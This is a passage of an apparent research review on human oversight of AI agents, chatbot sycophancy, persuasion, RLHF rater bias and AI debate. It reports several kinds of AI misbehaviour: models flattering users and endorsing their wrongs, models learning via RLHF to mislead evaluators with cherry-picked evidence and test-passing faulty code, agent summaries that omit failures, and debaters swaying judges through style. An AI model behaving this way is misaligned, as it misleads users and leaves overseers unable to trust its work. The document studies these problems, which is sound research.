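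Most dangerous commands would still get through, so the remaining prompts would also have to be easier to judge. Yan's participants, who read descriptions in plain language, refused 60% of unrequested actions when they had to approve every step. The tasks differ too much to compare this figure directly with the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command. Still, prompts that describe consequences instead of showing code are worth testing.

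Asking for approval only before irreversible actions also requires identifying those actions correctly. In a separate technical test, Yan's classifier sorted software tools by their likely consequences and failed to stop 14% of those that a "never" rule should have blocked. Reversibility is also an incomplete measure of harm, since an agent that reads someone's private messages changes no files but cannot restore that person's privacy.

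Approving a plan in advance focuses people's attention on what they know best, since they already make most of the decisions about what to do. But a plan cannot cover what the agent discovers while carrying it out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do. A plan protects the user better if the software stops the agent and asks for approval again when the agent needs to go beyond the plan.

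Summaries let a person review finished work as a whole, for example by comparing a program's code before and after the agent changed it. The reviewer gets context that a single command lacks, but too late to stop an irreversible action. Agents' summaries may also leave out failures, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking them against the raw record of actions.

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions takes less time than reviewing all of them, but it misses rare events. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer examines a random 5%. There is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the sample contains none of the harmful ones. Random sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often an agent makes common mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch a single disastrous one. A reviewer looking for disasters would do better to start with deletions, payments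 and messages to outsiders.

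## Flattery, persuasion and attachment to chatbots

A log can record which files an agent deleted and what payments it made, but it doesn't show how a chatbot affected the person talking to it. Even if the chatbot makes no factual errors, that person may come away more convinced that they are right, or may start to prefer the chatbot's company to other people's.

### Politeness to a desktop computer

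People treated computers socially long before computers could hold a conversation. In *Computers are social actors*, Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) asked experienced computer users to complete a tutoring session on a computer and then rate how well it had taught them. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, and others on a different computer or on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more favorably, much as students speak more kindly of a teacher to the teacher's face. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* reports a related experiment, in which people considered a computer's praise more valid when it praised another computer than when it praised itself.

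One experiment suggests that these people were reacting to the machine itself rather than being polite to its programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human computer interaction*, gave all participants the same interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently.

Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. The effect may hold only while a technology is new. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had already found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer identified as human than one identified as a computer. The 1994 result is therefore a weak guide to how people treat a chatbot that answers in fluent prose and remembers their troubles, and researchers have to test this directly.

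### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They added another experiment on users in the version published in *Science* in 2026 under the same title.

In response to general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The *Science* paper reports that the models' rate was "48% higher". This seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the paper's chart shows differences from the human rate. The models' rate covers only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the action. A typical model gave 885 such answers to 3,027 requests, so most of its replies did neither.

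The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them 51% of the time. This is limited evidence of flattery because the models could answer only "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", so random answers would have cleared about 50%. To distinguish flattery from poor judgment, we also need to know how often the models condemn people whom the forum cleared.

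In the third test, users described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models took a clear side on only some of these acts and endorsed 47% of those, or roughly one in ten of all the acts described. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and current models may behave differently.

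Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such endorsement affects people. In two experiments, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the AI approved.

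| Experiment | People | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval. The effects were smaller for real disputes, where people know much more about what happened and have had time to form a view. Nobody checked whether participants actually apologised afterwards.

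Participants preferred the AI that approved of them. They rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "honest".

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply was worse, but its approval influenced their judgment just as much. Labeling a chatbot as a machine therefore may not protect its users, and a flattering friend could do the same damage. But a chatbot flatters more readily and talks to more people.

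### Is it the flattery or the lack of disagreement?

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they cannot show whether flattery made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. They ran its replies through the model a second time to remove affirming language. Over three weeks of conversations about personal problems, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Some of the gap that Cheng measured may therefore exist because criticism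 made people less certain.

The evidence that agreement itself has an effect is stronger for political questions. Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them, or one without special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models.

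Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable ones did the opposite. The agreeable chatbots also made people think of themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. People considered them unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The experts in Anthropic's trial seldom mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so they may also have failed to notice its influence.

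To separate two parts of sycophancy, the third experiment had some chatbots supply facts on the user's side and others offer only validation. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If a developer removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts, the chatbot would be less pleasant but would still push people towards extremes.

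*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why selective facts are so effective. Suppose someone is trying to work out a hidden rule for number sequences and thinks there is a 20% chance that the rule is "each number is two more than the last". Say a sequence such as 4, 6, 8 is five times as likely to turn up if the guess is right as if it is wrong. Three such examples multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, from 1 to 4 to about 31 to 1, which makes the person 97% sure.

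That reasoning is correct if the examples come from the true rule. But a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the guess, and it would have picked the same ones whether the guess was right or wrong. The examples are therefore no evidence for the guess, and the person's confidence should stay at 20%. A test that checks each statement for accuracy would miss this error, because every example can be true even when the conclusion is badly mistaken.

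In an experiment with this kind of puzzle, the confidence of 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. Other participants saw random sequences that obeyed the true rule. They had to deal with numbers that contradicted their guesses, and were much more likely to discover the rule.

The problem can grow over a long conversation, because the user's new confidence shapes the next question. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model of this feedback loop. A user has a hunch about a pattern in stock prices, the chatbot affirms it, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can end up nearly certain of something false. The model shows that this is mathematically possible but doesn't estimate how many real users it happens to. A tester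 who grades only the first reply could therefore miss a problem that develops by the twentieth.

### The GPT-4o update that testers thought felt "off"

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

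The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on the model. Automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good. Safety tests focused on direct harms by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and there was no test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

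The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear from early use and user feedback, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. People like agreement, so a test that measures liking will favour the more sycophantic model, and adding users will only increase the statistical confidence in that result. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's later admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

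But people noticed this particular failure over a weekend, and a test for excessive agreement would probably have found it before release. OpenAI promised to add such tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The account is the company's own, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected.

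Testing for sycophancy is harder when a question has no right answer. For such cases, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire, *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, by having 877 people rate conversations between a user and a chatbot. Its eight items fall into three groups: uncritical agreement (the chatbot supported the user's view and did not question it), obsequiousness (it flattered the user and seemed eager to please) and excitement. Language models can also fill in the questionnaire, and their ratings reliably separated chatbots told to be sycophantic from chatbots told to challenge the user. A developer could therefore use a language model to rate thousands of conversations.

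People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. They disliked obsequiousness but liked excitement, so a developer responding to users' complaints may remove only the obsequiousness.

### Warm models make more mistakes

Developers might hope to make a chatbot kind without making it agree with everything. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher tested what happens when a model learns a warmer style, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They had a language model rewrite ordinary answers with more empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, and told it to preserve every factual detail. They then trained several models on the rewritten answers.

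The warmer models made more factual errors than the originals and more often confirmed a user's false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and ability hardly changed, but those tests consist of bare questions, with no sign of a user's mood or the answer they hope for.

This seems to conflict with Cheng's experiment on tone, in which a warm, informal style made no significant difference to how far people were swayed. But Cheng's team changed only the wording of each reply, while training can change what a model says as well as how it says it. People also find it hard to comfort and correct someone at the same time, and a model may have learned this pattern from human conversation. Testers can check for the problem by asking a model the same factual question with and without a mistaken belief and a sad story attached.

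### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Some people use chatbots for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to study the effects. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked.

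Differences between the trial's assigned groups can show cause and effect, but differences between people who chose to talk for longer and those who chose to stop early cannot, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Press coverage of such studies easily mixes up these two kinds of result. The table gives the main estimates, in points on each scale.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence on the chatbot (scale 1–5) | Assigned by chance? |
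|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are tiny. They are also not purely effects of the assignment, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time people spent with the chatbot, and the assignment itself changed that time. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and those who typed used it for 4.4. If longer use makes people lonelier, adjusting for time hides the harm the voice causes by lengthening use. If the last row gives the change for each extra minute a day, and the extra time causes that change, the expressive voice's extra 1.8 minutes would add about 0.05 points of loneliness,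 more than the 0.03 points the voice appears to remove.

People who spent more time with the chatbot also socialised less and showed more signs of compulsive use. The researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable people had been at the start, which makes the link more informative than one from a single survey. But a bad month could still have led some people both to stay at home and to talk to ChatGPT more.

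Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about heavy users, because average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did have a comparison group without a chatbot. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

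### Longer studies and real conversations

The newest long experiment is a three-week trial that Ibrahim and colleagues ran in early 2026 with 1,364 people. People in three of the groups had 12 conversations with GPT-4o about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The model was sycophantic for one group, neutral for another and challenging for the third. A fourth group had no chatbot.

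People who used the sycophantic version came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The average gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. This difference is small, since a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the other group about 56% of the time.

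They did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own opinions. Feeling understood and humility were among the trial's main planned outcomes, but satisfaction was exploratory, so the finding about it needs repeating. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support was likely to be bad for people, so ordinary conversations may have less effect. If the finding is confirmed, a company could not detect the harm from its chat logs, because they don't show how satisfied people are with their friends.

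In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic version, typically because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Letting users choose a personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The longer-term evidence is only observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Time spent with other people in person accounted for most of that association, as one would expect if chatbots displace human company.

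The year-long study is weaker evidence than its length might suggest. It measured people's later chatbot use, social life and well-being in the same survey, so it cannot show which came first. Someone who loses a partner may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for all of those reasons. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also did not return. The randomised trial found no displacement in three weeks, which could mean that displacement is slow or isn't happening.

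Developers can also look for signs of harm in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, which they call disempowerment potential. In the worrying cases, Claude endorsed stories of persecution, passed firm moral judgment on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

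Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were much more common in areas such as relationships and lifestyle. At a rate of one in two thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 severe cases daily. The rate also rose over time, which could reflect a change in the model, in its users or in what they were willing to discuss.

Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more disempowerment potential. Together with the GPT-4o episode and the experiments by Cheng and by Ibrahim, this is strong evidence that user approval cannot be used to test for this kind of harm. Training on approval can worsen the harm by teaching a model to flatter.

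The analysis covers real use on a huge scale, but it identifies potential harm in transcripts and, unlike the trials, doesn't establish what happened to people afterwards. It also counts conversations, so it could miss a user whose dependence builds up over many chats that each look harmless.

Simulated conversations offer a faster check. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests how chatbots respond over many turns to a user who has withdrawn from other people and treats the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. Researchers disagree about whether AI companions do harm on average, and the paper cites some studies that found less loneliness and others that found more. The test cases are deliberately extreme, so that encouraging the user's dependence would be wrong on either view. Such a test can show that a chatbot behaves badly in these situations, but not how often real users end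 up in them.

Developers could run trials too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction, a trial needs roughly 400 people in each group. A three-week trial with 800 people is feasible before a major release. A year-long trial would take too long, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and hardly anyone would still be using the tested version when the trial ended.

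### Chatbots that set out to persuade

A sycophantic chatbot strengthens opinions that people already hold, but someone can also instruct a chatbot to change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. The paper compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. Champion debaters might do better in person, because the contest took place in writing and AI can write a paragraph of relevant facts in seconds.

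Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and whether it tailored its arguments to the person.

Additional training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than model size or the exploitation of personal data, which many people had feared would make models persuasive. These increases are relative, so a model that normally moved people by 8 points on a 100-point scale would move them by about 12 after a 51% increase.

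The methods worked by getting the models to present more information. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. A model made to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones, so this finding does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

A developer who tests a model only with neutral instructions and no further training will therefore underestimate how persuasive it can become. Anyone with access to the model can write new instructions, and anyone who can download it can train it further. A safety test should include both. It should also check the model's accuracy when it argues for a position, because a model that answers factual questions reliably may be much less accurate then.

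Chatbots' ability to persuade can also do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

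Persuasion therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Well-known conspiracy theories are mostly false, so there is plenty of true evidence against them, and the model didn't need to invent any. There is less true evidence to support each side of a disputed political question.

The two-month follow-up also makes this a better test than most of the others described here, because it showed that the change lasted. But researchers paid the participants to talk to a chatbot that disagreed with them. When Rathje's participants could choose, they consistently preferred a chatbot that took their side.

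## People as raters and judges of AI systems

Developers train chatbots on human judgments of their answers, so people's liking for agreement can shape a chatbot long before they talk to it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgment affects every stage of that training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. Its influence is most direct in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

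### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

A rater sees a prompt with two answers from the model and picks the better one. Developers usually ask for a choice instead of a score because people use scales differently, so one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5.

The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, *r*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*:

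P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that the rater will choose the first. If the first answer leads by one point, the chance rises to 73%, and if it leads by two points, to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible.

Finally, the reward model stands in for the raters. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If this optimisation worked perfectly, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

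old probability × exp(*r* ÷ β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Random mistakes by raters do little lasting damage. Suppose many raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and each picks the right one 70% of the time. The right answer then scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30), or 0.85 points, higher than the wrong one. If the raters were more careless and picked it only 60% of the time, it would still lead by 0.41 points. More comparisons also make it less likely that chance puts the wrong answer ahead.

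A bias that raters share does not average out. Suppose the wrong answer agrees with something the user said, and 55% of raters prefer it for that reason. That gives it a lead of 0.20 points, and collecting a million more comparisons would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. With β at 0.1, optimisation then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 7.4. A model that used to give each answer half the time would now give the flattering one 88% of the time, although only 55% of raters preferred it.

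*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and still finds sycophancy. It therefore attributes sycophancy to raters' preferences rather than to the reward model's failure to learn them, which means that hiring more raters with the same preferences would not help. The paper proposes correcting the reward instead.

### Do raters reward agreement and persuasion?

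*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) looked for this bias and found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. It also examined about 15,000 human comparisons of the sort that developers use for training. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). That alone doesn't prove the raters were wrong, since users are often right. But in a test on common misconceptions, a reward model scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, the model still scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

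In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

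| Task and source of the reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Story questions, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points more after training |

The models barely became more accurate. On the story questions, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they learned to write faulty code that passed the evaluators' own tests and was harder to read.

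Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but found serious problems with it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was given no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

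They retrained only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Part of the change also came from using a newer model, since accuracy didn't fall even when they put the shortened stories back, although the model then learned little. Still, the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, and better evidence of what happens when no part of the training process can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so that a model can improve its score only by being more persuasive. Developers can usually avoid that situation by supplying the missing text, but they may be unable to when a task exceeds the raters' knowledge.

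Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They point out that optimising for feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in products, though that feedback came from users rather than paid raters, as in the GPT-4o update.

### A debate with people in place of machines

One way to help a rater who can't check an answer is to have a second AI system argue against it. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best way to win.

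A short debate between two AI systems can settle a question with many considerations. Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects to Bali because the user's passport won't arrive in time, the second replies that an express service takes two weeks, and the first has no answer. If the first system is a strong debater, it would have raised any better objection it had, so the user can choose Bali without hearing about flights, prices and weather.

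Whether debate works depends on the judge, so Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the field should study judges directly. Because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed replacing the two AI debaters with people, one arguing for the truth and the other lying, to test whether honesty was the winning strategy. Both debaters would need practice, because an honest debater's win over an unskilled liar would be weak evidence that honesty is the better strategy.

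Their first prototype was a game in which two debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Both can see the image, but the judge cannot. The debaters make claims about it and draw rectangles to show where things are, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. In their example, the honest debater points out a dog's long, floppy ear. The liar replies that part of it is a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater then asks what should be next to such an ear, and the dispute narrows to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel can expose the lie.

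Irving and Askell list nine things they would like a test of debate to have, and the game has most of them.

| What a good test has | In the single-pixel game |
|---|---|
| A right answer that the experimenters know | Yes: the photograph shows a cat or a dog |
| A plausible wrong answer | Yes: the judge sees almost nothing |
| Debaters who know more than the judge | Yes: only they see the image |
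| An argument too long to give in full | Yes: it would cover a huge number of pixels |
| Some facts the judge can check | Yes: the revealed pixels |
| Enough questions and people for firm results | Plenty of questions, since any image will do |
| No "tells" that give a liar away | No: the judge can ask both debaters to list details quickly, which is hard for a liar |
| A link to known human biases (optional) | No |
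| Realism (ideally) | No |

The honest debater usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell were wary of treating this as a result. They also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who had watched the debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a later debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest expert. With only one debate of each kind, the evidence is anecdotal, but it suggested that the rules matter a great deal.

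"AI Safety via Debate" conjectures that debate amplifies whatever ability the judge has. A judge who can follow an argument they couldn't have invented, and who gives up a mistaken belief once somebody exposes it, should reach better answers than they would alone. If a judge welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice, they would reward debaters for confirming it, and training would make the debaters better at flattery. Debate would then help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. The paper presents this only as an intuition and notes that the threshold might vary by question.

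If there is a threshold, researchers need to know who is above it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and found that brief training improved ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could similarly find or train "superjudges". To do that, researchers would need to know whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on another, because debate is meant for questions where nobody can check the verdict.

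### What happened when people judged debates

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first large tests in 2022. People who knew a long text wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to difficult questions about it. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. A second experiment added a round of counterarguments, which did not help either. Judges in the first experiment were more accurate when they were given extracts that people had chosen from the text.

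Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with questions of the same kind. Their judges could not see the text, but the debaters could reveal short quotations from it, and the judges could question them over several rounds. For comparison, other judges heard from a single *consultant*, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a consultant, and the debates were about a third shorter.

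In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, again with a text that the judges could not see. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models as judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to argue.

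Access to the text most likely explains the difference. Judges can rely on a genuine quotation as a fact, like the revealed pixel. Michael's and Khan's judges depended on the debaters for such facts, while Parrish's judges gained nothing from arguments but did gain from extracts. Debate may therefore have helped by passing on information instead of by exposing lies. But a consultant can quote too, and debate still did better, presumably because an opponent supplies the passages that a dishonest consultant leaves out. Michael's judges also had more rounds and could ask questions, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

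*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes between tasks where some evidence is hidden from the judge and tasks where the judge sees everything, such as a programming problem and a proposed solution. Debate among language models has a weaker record when the judge sees everything. Drawing on research into such debates, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helps on these tasks only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

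The comparison with consultants is also open to objection. In Michael's experiment, the researchers assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so someone who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. An ordinary chatbot argues for the answer its training favours. If that answer is right 90% of the time, a user who always accepts it will do better than the judges in either experiment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which help for human judges brought no overall improvement over ordinary use of a capable model. It also states that no published experiment was known in which any scalable oversight method had done better than such ordinary use.

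The right baseline for debate depends on the risk. Debate should be compared with an ordinary chatbot if the concern is a model that makes honest mistakes, and it has not yet outperformed that baseline with human judges. If the model might deliberately argue for a false answer, its usual accuracy is not reassuring, and a consultant who is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for it.

Newer trials have tested judges who already hold an opinion. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about disputed factual claims judged about 10% more accurately with debate than with a consultant. Carro and colleagues chose ten obscure scientific and technical topics, such as "mirror life", and balanced their judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between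 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Neither debater had access to a hidden text.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a significant improvement, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. These percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and a rough calculation puts the gap between the two final scores between 6 points in the consultant's favour and 24 points in debate's favour. The evidence that people corrected themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence that debate works better than a consultant. Other judges who read a debate before a group discussion also improved, and the two groups of debate readers together were right 61.3% of the time after reading. Judges who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, so an organisation could act on confident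 verdicts and check the rest further.

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges and found little evidence of a clear threshold of ability. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These two results fit the conjecture, but Claude Sonnet 4, a far stronger judge than Gemma, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Human judges started lowest and gained the most. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more able than the judge, but comparing humans with these models can't test this because they differ in too many ways.

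The other large trial of 2026 tested whether a debater can win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a particular weakness in human judgment, by making them longer, adding jargon, including logical fallacies or repeatedly returning to an early claim. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect was guilty, with a bonus for being right.

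The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had moved at least one of six AI judges, so the figure shows what a debater can achieve with selected speeches, not the effect in an average debate. It is still relevant to training because training also selects whatever wins.

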